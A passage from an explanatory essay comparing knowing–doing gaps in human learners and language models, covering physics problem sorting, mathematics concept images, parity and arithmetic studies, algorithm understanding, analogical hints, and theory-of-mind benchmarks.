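| Everything together | All four in one pile | 4 |
| Everything separate | Four piles of one | 2 |

Someone who likes large piles can thus be as far from a tidy expert as someone who sorts by appearance. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that the largest difference between people was whether they were "stackers", who made a few large piles, or "spreaders", who made many small ones. This had little to do with expertise. The difference between professors and students was only the second largest source of variation.

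In the dissertation *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) analysed which sets of problems best separate experts from novices. The problems should come from a wide range of chapters, need different methods of solution, and be easy. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) add in a conference paper, *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, that a surprisingly small number of carefully chosen problems is enough.

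Choosing problems this way is legitimate for testing whether experts and novices use different cues. If every spring problem were also an energy problem, sorting by appearance and sorting by principle would produce the same piles. But a set built to separate the groups can't show how often appearance misleads novices on an ordinary exam. The 1981 contrast is best read as a real tendency that a well-chosen set makes obvious, not as a fixed property of novices.

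### GPT-5 sorts an exam

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave a sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model released that year. Since the original cards were unavailable, Kortemeyer used 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams from 2008 and 2009. The questions did not come from a textbook, which makes it less likely that they were in the model's training data. Kortemeyer asked the model to sort the problems "based on similarity of solution", and it sorted them in one batch.

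GPT-5 sorted the problems into 18 categories, such as forces and Newton's laws, energy and work, circuits, and optics. Kortemeyer concludes that these categories were relevant to the solution, unlike a novice's. None was for ramps or pulleys, and the energy category included rotational energy. This suggests that the model grouped at least some problems about spinning objects with other energy problems, which is the sort of grouping the graduate students made in 1981.

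Other categories are less impressive. One combined the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, with radioactive decay. These topics appear in the same part of a physics course, but the solutions to their problems are not very similar. Photoelectric problems usually need an equation for the energy of a single particle of light, while decay problems usually need one for how a quantity shrinks over time. The category "circuits" names a kind of object, much like "springs", which Mason and Singh count as a surface feature when it is the only reason for grouping problems together.

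A model can learn such topic labels from textbooks, whose chapters put problems about collisions under momentum and problems about lenses under optics. A label learned this way is a surface feature, though a more sophisticated one than the presence of a ramp. Kortemeyer's scoring rule makes reliance on these labels hard to detect, because it treats "energy conservation" as too abstract if the category covers both mechanics and electricity. The rule therefore favours narrower categories, which are more likely to match chapter headings.

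The test also had only one run, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 would make the same piles again, as the people in 1981 did. Kortemeyer was the only judge and had no human group sort the same questions. The published table omits one of the 60 questions, question 7 of the second exam, and includes an administrative question with no physics in it. Neither problem affects the conclusion much, but a second judge would probably have noticed the missing question.

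### Changing the story and keeping the physics

Another way to find out whether someone relies on surface features is to change those features and see whether the answer changes. Kortemeyer did this with ChatGPT in 2023 to check whether it had memorized the Force Concept Inventory. He gave the last question a new scenario and reordered the answers, and ChatGPT's performance on the question did not change.

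However, only one question was altered. If such changes made ChatGPT fail one time in five, testing a single altered question would miss the problem 80% of the time. The result is weak evidence against memorization of that question and provides little evidence about the other 29.

The 2025 paper includes a more informative problem, though again only one. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale have a combined mass of 815 kg, and the cable pulls up with a force of 9,410 newtons. The solver must find the scale's reading in this case, then on the Moon with the same cable force, and then on Earth with a 12 kg toddler in place of the woman.

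Call the person's mass *m*, the total mass *M*, the pull of the cable *T* and the acceleration *a*. Newton's second law for everything together, and for the person alone, gives

*T* − *Mg* = *Ma*

*N* − *mg* = *ma*

where *N* is the reading. Solving the first equation for *a* and substituting it in the second gives *N* = *mT*/*M*. Gravity has dropped out, so moving to the Moon changes nothing, and the scale reads 645 newtons in both places. Replacing the woman does matter, and in a slightly awkward way. The toddler has a fifth of her mass, but the total mass also falls, so the reading is 137 newtons and not a fifth of 645, which is 129.

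Students commonly recalculate the answer for the Moon without noticing that it can't change, or they divide by five for the toddler. GPT-5 worked with symbols, showed that gravity cancels and got all three parts right. Asking it to act like an undergraduate changed its tone more than its method. But Kortemeyer had published a study of this problem a decade earlier, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. A new version with a different story and different numbers would be a better test.

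Small changes in wording can also have large effects on a recent model. When Tufino and colleagues replaced the word "comoving", GPT-5.2 made far fewer errors. That change wasn't purely superficial, because the word's technical meaning could reasonably lead a reader to a different problem. To change only surface features, a new wording must leave a careful reader with the same problem. Researchers can check this by having physicists solve both versions.

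A drop in a model's score on altered problems would not by itself distinguish it from people. The Pittsburgh students, for example, did much worse on the problem of the car pushing the truck when the pair was speeding up. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on deep structure to judge whether two problems had similar solutions, but that similar surface features clearly made their judgments worse. Outside physics, people's logical reasoning also depends on what an argument is about, and people often fail to notice that a solution they have just read fits a new problem.

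To judge the size of a drop, researchers therefore need a human comparison on the same pairs of problems. They should also count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If 20 of 100 answers become wrong and 15 become right, the score falls by only five points, although at least 35 answers have changed. If a model's answers vary from one try to the next, researchers would also have to ask each version of a problem several times, since some answers would have changed without any rewording.

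### Good sorting with poor solving

Sorting a problem requires much less than solving it, because the sorter only has to find a suitable label, and the wording often makes the label obvious. Chi and colleagues cite research in which college students could categorize algebra problems very quickly, sometimes after only the first phrase. Someone who hears "a river steamer" may guess that the problem is about going upstream and downstream. To solve it, that person still has to decide which quantities matter, write the right equation and calculate correctly.

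Someone who sorts problems by surface features can still label a pile with the name of a real principle. In a second sorting task, Chi and colleagues included two problems that mentioned energy but depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A novice put both in a pile called "Conservation of Energy". The label looks expert, and only the problems in the pile show that the novice was matching words. GPT-5's sorting would be more convincing if the task had included problems like these, where the wording suggests one principle but the solution needs another.

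GPT-5 also answered the two exams it had sorted, getting 27 of 30 questions right on the first and 25 of 30 on the second. Its errors were mostly on questions that required reading circuit diagrams or drawing the paths of light rays with a ruler. It had categories for both circuits and optics, so these errors show a gap between sorting and solving. But they probably had more to do with the drawings than with physics principles, as with GPT-5.2 and the drone over the river, so they are not good evidence that GPT-5 failed to understand circuits.

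People show the reverse pattern, sorting problems badly even when they know the principle involved. In Mason and Singh's study, some professors put problems under the wrong principle, and some of them corrected themselves when asked to reconsider or to outline a solution. One introductory student knew that Newton's laws applied but chose "friction" as a category because "force" seemed too vague. Poor sorting can therefore reflect haste or a different understanding of the task's purpose.

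Even a physically sound sorter may not match the answer key, because many problems have more than one good solution. Chi and colleagues used a pair of problems that differ only in the question. A man of mass *M*<sub>1</sub> lowers himself from a height *X* on a rope that passes over a pulley to a lighter block of mass *M*<sub>2</sub>. One version asks for the tension in the rope, and they classify it as a force problem. The other asks for the man's speed when he reaches the ground, and they classify it as an energy problem. Conservation of energy gives

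*v*² = 2*gX*(*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>)

But Newton's second law gives the acceleration as *g*(*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>), and the formula *v*² = 2*aX* then leads to the same speed. Someone who groups both problems under Newton's second law has a correct method for each. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their problems have two solutions and say they classified these by the simplest or most elegant one. Several professors told Mason and Singh that any correct method should count as expert.

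Sorting is therefore a poor keystone for mechanics. A good sort is some evidence that a person or model connects a problem's wording with a principle, especially if the wording is misleading. But neither a good sort nor a bad one shows whether they can carry out the solution.

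## Mathematics learners who can state a rule but do not use it

A physics student has to work out which law applies to a problem, but a mathematics question often names the concept, as in "Is this a function?", and the definition is enough to answer it. So when a student states the definition correctly and still answers wrongly, difficulty finding the right principle can't explain the error.

### Definitions and the images behind them

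Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, distinguish a concept definition, the words that specify a concept, from a student's concept image, which is everything the student associates with the concept, including pictures, examples, properties and procedures. For example, a child who has subtracted only positive numbers may have noticed that subtraction always makes a number smaller. This becomes part of the child's concept image and causes trouble when negative numbers appear, since 5 − (−2) = 7.

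Parts of a student's concept image can contradict each other. Different questions activate different parts, and the student notices a conflict only when the conflicting parts are active at once. Tall and Vinner mention students who denied that √2 is a complex number, although they had defined real numbers as "complex numbers with imaginary part zero". Since √2 is a real number, their own definition makes it complex. A language model is incoherent in the same way when it rejects its own example.

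Another case comes with numbers. Tall asked 36 mathematics students who had just arrived at an English university for the limit of this sum as *n* grows:

1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … + 9/10<sup>*n*</sup>

The students also had to say whether 0.999… equals 1 or is just less than 1. The sum approaches 1.999…, so its limit can be 2 only if 0.999… equals 1. But 14 of the 36 students (39%) answered that the limit is 2 and that 0.999… is less than 1. In a later test, the students had to write several decimals as fractions, with 0.333… just before 0.999…, and 13 of those 14 said that 0.999… equals 1. One student wrote "rubbish" after working out that 0.999… must be three times a third.

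GPT-4o contradicted its own examples in about 32% of cases, a rate similar to the students'. But GPT-4o's rate is an average over many concepts, while the students' rate comes from one pair of questions about a notoriously confusing number.

### Students who give the definition and then ignore it

To measure a knowing–doing gap, we need people who have stated the definition correctly. For limits, there are very few of them. The formal definition says that *f*(*x*) has the limit *c* as *x* approaches *a* if, for every *ε* > 0, there is a *δ* > 0 such that

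0 < |*x* − *a*| < *δ* implies |*f*(*x*) − *c*| < *ε*

The limit of *f*(*x*) as *x* approaches *a* is *c* if *f*(*x*) stays as close to *c* as you like, provided that *x* is close enough to *a* but not equal to it. Of 70 first-year students with good school grades in mathematics, only four gave a correct formal definition. Another 14 tried and got it wrong, and 31 described a movement, such as *f*(*x*) "approaching" *c*. When Tall and Vinner asked the four to explain why (*x*³ − 1)/(*x* − 1) has the limit 3 as *x* approaches 1, three used the formal definition and the fourth described a movement. So one in four of the students who could state the definition did not use it, but four people are too few to tell us much.

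Two years later, during a lecture and without warning, Tall and Vinner asked 22 of the students whether this statement is true: if *f*(*x*) approaches *b* as *x* approaches *a*, and *g*(*y*) approaches *c* as *y* approaches *b*, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) approaches *c* as *x* approaches *a*. All but one said it was true, and they refused to change their minds when pressed.

The theorem is false. Let *f*(*x*) be 0 for every *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be 0 except at *y* = 0, where it is 1. Both functions have the limit 0 at 0, because the limit of *g* there does not depend on *g*(0). But *g*(*f*(*x*)) is 1 for every *x*, so its limit is 1, not 0. Anyone who pictures a limit as one quantity moving closer to another will miss this, because the picture leaves out the case where *f*(*x*) already equals its limit.

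The result of 21 out of 22 shows how little two years of working with the definition changed the students' intuition. It can't be read as a 95% failure rate among students who could state the definition, because Tall and Vinner didn't ask them to state it that day, and most of the original 70 couldn't have done so two years earlier.

Vinner and Dreyfus came closer to the right measurement in 1989. According to Stevens's *Concept Image*, they gave a questionnaire about functions to 271 college students in Israel and 36 junior high school teachers who had not majored in mathematics. Under the modern definition, a function assigns each element of one set exactly one element of another. Each parcel weight has exactly one postage price, so the price is a function of weight even though it jumps at certain weights.

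However, most textbook examples are smooth curves with a single formula, and many respondents expected every function to look like that. The most common reason they gave for their answers, that each input must have only one value, was sound. But others argued that a function could not have a break in its graph, follow different rules on different parts of its domain, or have an exceptional point.

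Vinner and Dreyfus counted the people in each group who gave the modern definition but did not use it in their answers. They called this compartmentalization, which means holding two potentially conflicting ideas of a concept and using them on different occasions. It was less common among students whose degrees required more advanced mathematics. If we divide the number who gave the definition but did not use it by the total number who gave it, we get a human version of the conditional failure rate.

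The analogy with the potemkin rate of Mancoridis and colleagues fails in two ways. Vinner and Dreyfus counted people rather than answers, and they counted failures to use the definition rather than errors. Suppose that half the students who state the definition rely on formulas instead, that this misleads them on one question in five, and that there are no other errors. The rate of non-use is then 50%, but only 10% of the answers are wrong. A right answer can hide non-use. All 41 students in a different group, studied by Tall and Vinner, correctly said that *x*² is a continuous function, but one reason given was that it has only one formula, which has nothing to do with continuity.

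The other difference is that no one checks whether a model used its definition to reach a right answer. GPT-4o may have classified many haikus correctly because they resembled other haikus, without counting syllables. These would count as failures to use the definition by Vinner and Dreyfus's standard, so the model's rate of such failures could be higher than its potemkin rate.

Some of the wrong answers about functions may also have come from the wording. One question was about a function whose values all equal each other, such as *y* = 3, and some respondents answered *y* = *x*, whose values equal their inputs. Vinner and Dreyfus thought these students were unfamiliar with the terms used to describe functions. Teaching the definition of a function again would not fix that.

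### A definition on the table

Students see examples of functions and limits for years in school, which could explain why their images of these concepts are so strong. The mathematician Michael Ward bet the education researcher Barbara Edwards that his students would have fewer difficulties, or at least different ones, in abstract algebra, where words such as "coset" have little everyday meaning. Ward lost the bet, and *Surprises from mathematics education research* (Asghari, 2026) reviews the study he and Edwards published in 2004.

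Edwards and Ward interviewed eight students from Ward's group theory course, twice each. The students had written definitions in front of them throughout, so forgetting could not explain their errors. One task introduced a way to multiply cosets and asked whether the cosets form a group under it. Students used familiar operations instead of applying the definition. Some multiplied out brackets as in school algebra, and others took the union of the two sets.

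The even numbers show why taking the union of two cosets doesn't work. They have two cosets among the integers, the even numbers themselves and the odd numbers. We combine two cosets by adding a number from each. Odd plus odd is even and odd plus even is odd, so the result is always one of the two cosets, and together they form a group. The union of the even and odd numbers is all the integers, which is neither coset, so a student who takes the union would wrongly conclude that the cosets don't form a group.

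In mathematics, the definition determines what counts as a coset, so there is no prior fact for it to get wrong. Most dictionary definitions describe existing categories, and one that excluded armchairs from "chair" would be wrong. One participant explained that "you have to make the definitions from what something actually is", which is a reasonable view of most dictionary definitions but not of mathematical ones. Someone who hasn't learned this difference may recite a mathematical definition perfectly and drop it whenever it conflicts with what the thing seems to be.

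We can't tell how common this is from eight students of one teacher. Some of them may also have misunderstood the new definition, and being given a definition is not the same as knowing it. Asghari adds that mathematicians rely on images too, and that students need to learn when to trust the image and when to check the definition. So not using a definition is a failure only when the image gives a different answer.

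### Adults who call 798 odd

Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, tested whether the gap remains when the rule is one that everyone has mastered, unlike the rules for difficult topics such as limits and cosets. Adults judged whether numbers were odd or even, whether shapes were triangles, and which women qualified for a contest open only to grandmothers.

According to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*, 1,117 people took part in 13 versions of these tasks. Thirty-five were undergraduates, and the rest were volunteers from an online marketplace for small jobs. They lived in the United States and India and had varying amounts of education. Some versions added time pressure, spelled the numbers out in words or coloured individual digits, to test whether haste or misreading caused the errors.

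Most answers were right, but some people classified 798 as odd, and people often rejected scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides. They made these errors even without time pressure and when they could state the rule in full. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Lupyan works, reports that almost all participants knew that only the last digit decides whether a number is even, but that a significant minority still systematically mistook numbers like 798 for odd.

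Lupyan argues that people make these mistakes because they never fully separate a rule from the particular case in front of them. Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, so people represent it as more like an odd number than 400 is. Carelessness seems less likely, because when Lupyan asked people about their mistakes, only one admitted to a slip. Others defended their answers, saying for example that some numbers are more even than others.

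Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, note that many people who correctly call 798 even still say it is "less even" than 400. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule, which has no degrees. But these people may only mean that 400 is a more typical even number, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and someone who means that can still apply the rule perfectly. Their belief is therefore not a clear gap between knowing and doing, as the misclassifications are.

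These misclassifications are a problem for the keystone assumption. The definition of a haiku looked like a plausible keystone, and checking a number's last digit is even easier than counting syllables. If some adults who know the rule for even numbers still get 798 wrong, no definition is simple enough to guarantee its use. At most, we can say that people who state a simple rule will usually apply it correctly.

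### Good at the market, poor at school arithmetic

Some people have the opposite gap and can calculate in practice but not in the form schools teach. *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

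Researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities from child vendors. One might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees per kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees per kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, for a total of 37, and that the change was 163. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got such calculations right by their second try, mostly in their heads. But on a standard school test, only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

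The table shows the results from Delhi, where the schoolchildren took the same school test and sold goods in a pretend market.

| Task | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales of two goods each | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Hypothetical sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Two-digit subtraction on the school test | 51% | 76% |
| Division on the school test | 15% | 56% |

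The contrast between 97% and 15% for the market children is not quite fair, because making a sale doesn't require long division. Subtraction is a better comparison. Only about half the children could do a two-digit subtraction with borrowing on paper, yet taking 37 from 200 is at least as hard. Even here, the method may differ, since a seller can count up from 37 to 40, then to 100 and 200, without subtracting the way school teaches it.

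The schoolchildren did better than the market children on hypothetical sales, where they had unlimited time and most of them used pen and paper. When Banerjee and colleagues set a time limit in the pretend market and took the paper away in a later round, only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change. The researchers also read children a story about a boy who buys two vegetables with 200 rupees, and again gave them no paper. At the first attempt, 36% of the market children said correctly how much he had left, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren. The schoolchildren could often find the right calculation but needed a lot of writing to carry it out. They wrote down an average of 102 numbers each during the session, and some solved multiplications by adding the same number repeatedly.

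Scores differed much less between abstract and concrete questions that used the same numbers. The market children got 72% of the concrete questions right and 64% of the abstract ones, while the schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. The market children did only eight points better on the concrete questions, and the schoolchildren five points worse, so most of the gap between the market and the school test must come from other differences, such as the operations involved, the use of paper, and practice with particular goods and prices. Banerjee and colleagues found no evidence that stress or a lack of incentives explained the results.

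No one asked the market children to state a rule, so their results aren't exactly a case of using a rule without being able to state it. But the results show that a test that starts with formal knowledge would miss practical skill. If researchers had first asked the children in Delhi to do a written division and dropped everyone who failed, as the potemkin benchmark does with definitions, they would have excluded 85% of the market children before seeing how well those children could calculate.

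### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

A scale that covers both stating a rule and using it might allow a fairer comparison of people and models. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) proposes such a scale for algorithms and tries it on both groups. One of its two algorithms is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last remainder before zero.

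| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Solve a simple case | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show every step on a harder case | Do the same for 462 and 948 |
| 3. Representation | Write down the general procedure | Write code that works for any two whole numbers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find a case with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
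| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out the effect of changing the algorithm or its input | Decide whether doubling the larger number always requires more divisions |

A hard-coded program could pass the first three levels. The answer to the Level 4 example is 34, which comes before 55 in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Neighbouring pairs in that sequence shrink as slowly as possible under Euclid's method. The answer at Level 5 is no, since 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take only one.

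Reid and Vempala surveyed 34 students from algorithms courses and analysed 23 of them, 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. They excluded anyone who reported not understanding the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions. The average score was highest at Level 1 and fell at each later level. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates at Levels 4 and 5, but the differences at the first three levels were too small to distinguish from chance.

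Reid and Vempala gave the same kinds of questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall but below them at Level 5. It scored higher than the undergraduates at Levels 3, 4 and 5. They warn that this doesn't show GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than the undergraduates did, because the sample was small and the students may have been tired.

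The students were better at carrying out the algorithm than at writing code for it, while all three models wrote nearly perfect code but made more mistakes when they carried out the steps themselves. The models therefore had a knowing–doing gap that was reversed in the students. Reid and Vempala define Level 3 to include the first two levels, so a model that writes correct code but can't work through it by hand hasn't strictly reached Level 3. The assumption that anyone who can write the code can also run it by hand roughly holds for these students but not for the models.

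The likely reason is that code for famous algorithms is common in training data, as Reid and Vempala point out. Students, by contrast, work through many small cases by hand before they write a program. Neither order is obviously right for understanding.

The models also had trouble finding examples. The second algorithm, Ford–Fulkerson, calculates how much can flow through a network by adding one path at a time. One task was to give a network in which the algorithm would add exactly six paths. The easy answer is to connect the start to the end by six separate routes. Six of nine students gave this answer and the other three left it blank. None of the models' networks worked, as they were all too small, and they didn't seem to follow any pattern.

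### Whether people fail questions this easy

When asked about a true statement on common divisors, GPT-3.5 offered a counterexample in which both sides equalled 2, then concluded that they were not equal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified their failed counterexamples but kept producing new ones, sometimes until the text stopped making sense. Reid and Vempala saw neither behaviour in the students.

Some model errors look more severe than any of the human cases, such as treating 2 as different from 2 or calling "glow" a near rhyme for "leather". When people misapply a rule they know, we can usually name the competing idea that misled them. They may think 798 is odd because it contains a 7 and a 9, deny that a graph with a break shows a function because it doesn't fit their usual picture of one, or think a limit can never be reached because it is "approached". It is hard to think of a competing idea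 that would explain the model errors, which makes them the best candidates for failures with no adult counterpart.

There is little evidence that adults don't make these errors, though. Students who don't know an answer can leave a blank, as three did with the network, while the models nearly always wrote something. A blank and a nonsensical answer may reflect the same lack of knowledge, but only the nonsensical answer looks bizarre. Reid and Vempala's students had also all said they understood the algorithm.

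The samples are small too. If one adult in a hundred makes a particular absurd error, there is a 79% chance that no one in a group of 23 will make it. In a group of 300, the chance is 5%. Lupyan's study was large enough to reveal rare errors, and it found educated adults making mistakes about even numbers that few people would have predicted. No one seems to have run a study that large on slant rhymes or the sides of a triangle, with adults who had first stated the rule.

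## Knowledge that is used only after a hint

Interviews like Hestenes's can't easily show whether a hint reminds students of something they know or teaches it to them. Psychologists have studied this with experiments that control both what people learn beforehand and what the hint tells them.

### The general and the doctor

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

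One solution to Duncker's tumour problem is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Two of his 42 participants found it, both after prompting.

Gick and Holyoak gave some students a story with a similar solution. In it, a general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all with mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time. To use the story, a student has to match the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays, then work out what dividing the army means for the rays.

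The table gives results from two experiments, one in which students could reread the story and one in which they had to remember it.

| Condition | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story at hand, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Story memorized along with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story memorized along with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

In the second experiment, students first memorized three stories for what seemed to be a separate recall task. The hint was that "one of the stories you read before" might help, with no indication of which story or how. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Two of the three students who succeeded without a hint gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one in 15 used the story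 unprompted.

These were small groups of different people. In another experiment, 37 students memorized only the general's story and tried the problem both before and after the hint. Two had already solved it before reading the story. Of the other 35, 14 solved it without a hint, 12 more solved it after the hint, and nine never did. So nearly half of the 26 who could use the story did so only when told to. Ten other students read an irrelevant story and none solved the problem afterward, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

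### Why knowledge stays inert

Educators use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that someone has but doesn't use. According to the learning researcher Reed Stevens, the term comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who raised the problem in a 1916 talk to British mathematicians and mathematics educators. Whitehead called keeping knowledge from becoming inert "the central problem of education", as quoted in the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Whitehead’s Philosophy of Education*.

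*Inert Knowledge* (Renkl, Mandl and Gruber, 1996) reviews three types of explanation, which a German article, *Träges Wissen* (1996), also describes. The first is that people have the knowledge but don't retrieve it. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, this would mean that students remembered the general but didn't think of him when they read about the tumour. The second is that people store the knowledge in a form they can't apply, such as a story about roads and mines instead of a general method for concentrating a divided force. The third is that the knowledge was never general, because all knowledge is tied to the situation where people learn it.

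The success of the hint favours the first explanation, but the form of the knowledge matters too. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version of the story in which the general divides his army in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49% of the students who read this version solved the radiation problem, although they had the story at hand and a hint to use it. The students who failed didn't need to retrieve the story, so their difficulty must have been in applying it.

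In further experiments published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak added a statement of the general principle, or a diagram of it, to a single story. According to the abstract on CAUSEweb, a website for statistics teachers, neither helped much. Both helped a great deal when students read two stories with the same solution, and students who described the stories' similarity well were more likely to solve the new problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that reading two stories instead of one improved results both before and after the hint. If retrieval had been the only problem, the hint should have removed the advantage of reading two stories.

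The explanation that knowledge is always tied to a situation is harder to test. Students who got the hint did apply an idea from warfare to a medical problem, which seems to count against this explanation. But a defender could reply that the hint made the recall task and the medical problem part of a single situation.

### What a successful hint shows

These experiments suggest a way to diagnose a knowing–doing gap:

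1. Someone fails to apply a piece of knowledge.
2. A reminder adds no new information.
3. With the reminder, the person succeeds.
4. Therefore the person already had the knowledge and had not called it up.

The second premise is hard to satisfy. Gick and Holyoak's hint contained nothing about rays, and people who weren't given the general's story almost never found the solution, so the content must have come from the story. But the hint did tell students that one of three stories was relevant, so they could try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak say this strategy would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might be useful.

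Gick and Holyoak also suggest that the hint may change the knowledge. A recall task encourages people to store a story in detail, and a hint to use it may lead them to think about it more abstractly. The hint would then help them both retrieve the knowledge and put it into a usable form.

Noticing that a principle applies is part of using it, and the physics novices who were misled by ramps and springs failed at that part. A successful hint therefore shows that a person can do the rest once someone else has noticed that the principle applies, not that they already had everything they needed to use it.

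### Models that know what Mary doesn't know

Researchers have used similar reminders to test language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, present 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions with two options each:

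- Belief: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgment: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues call the first question explicit theory of mind and the other two applied. A model has a knowing–doing gap if it answers that Mary is unaware of the mould but then predicts that she will report it.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested three fairly small open models on these stories and tried two kinds of help. For the reminder, they asked the model the belief question, then placed that question and the model's answer before the behaviour or judgment question. For the worked example, they showed the model one behaviour question from the same family of scenarios with its correct answer.

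| Model and help | Belief | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no help | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| With reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| With worked example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no help | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| With reminder | 83.6% | 62.0% | 85.4% |
| With worked example | 81.2% | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B, no help | 100% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| With reminder | 100% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
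| With worked example | 100% | 73.4% | 26.8% |

Without help, Llama's conditional failure rate on behaviour was about 71%. Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses about such gaps. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a behaviour (a capacity limitation), or it may have the relevant social knowledge but apply it inconsistently (latent competence). Latent competence resembles the retrieval explanation of inert knowledge.

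The reminder more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour, but guessing could explain much of the gain. Without the reminder, Llama scored 28.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually chose what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. If the reminder had only broken this habit and left Llama to guess, its score would still have risen by 21 of the 34 points it gained. The students' improvement on the radiation problem is stronger evidence of latent competence, because they had to produce the solution themselves and could hardly have guessed it.

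The belief scores are also weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answer is always "no" to the belief question and "reasonable" to the judgment question. A model that tends to give negative answers would do very well on belief and very badly on judgment without reasoning about either. GPT-oss scored 100% on belief and 3.1% on judgment. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the truth, because a model could answer those from the facts alone, but including a few would show whether a model ever answers "yes" to the belief question.

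The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Gu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 54.6% on judgment without help, about twice its score in the later study by Saxena and colleagues. The reminder lowered the model's score to 27.2% in the earlier study but raised it in the later one. One difference is that Gu and colleagues had the model reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the written options. A student's score might also change a little with the answer format, but a reminder that helps in one format and hurts in another is poor evidence about what the model knows.

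### Better predictions and worse judgments

With the worked example, Llama's score on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, while its score on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen showed the same pattern. If the example had simply led the models to use what they knew about the character's beliefs, both scores should have risen, because both questions depend on the same belief.

The models may instead have learned something narrower from the example, such as that the right answer to a behaviour question is the ordinary action, like paying. This wouldn't help with judgment, where the question already includes what the character did. GPT-oss did improve on judgment, but it improved more, to 42.2%, when the example came from a different family of scenarios. That also suggests the example helped more with the type of question than with the particular situation.

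Saxena and colleagues also briefly trained each model on the answered example before asking the new question. Training alone raised Llama's score on behaviour to 37.1%, and training combined with the reminder raised it to 69.7%, only 6.5 points more than the reminder alone. They conclude that models can do better than their unaided scores suggest, but they do not claim that the required knowledge was already stored in the models. They also caution that a model that fails with one kind of help may succeed with another.

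DynToM, a harder test, follows characters through five scenes and asks about their mental states and how these change. When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama a table of the correct mental states in each scene, its overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. Worked examples raised the score to 32.6%, so the model could do better than it did with the table.

### How much of the work the reminder does

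The reminder adds information even though the answer it contains is the model's own, because the researchers choose the question. The model could infer many things about Mary, such as that she wants a snack, and the reminder points to the one that decides the final answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it also alerts the model that awareness may be relevant.

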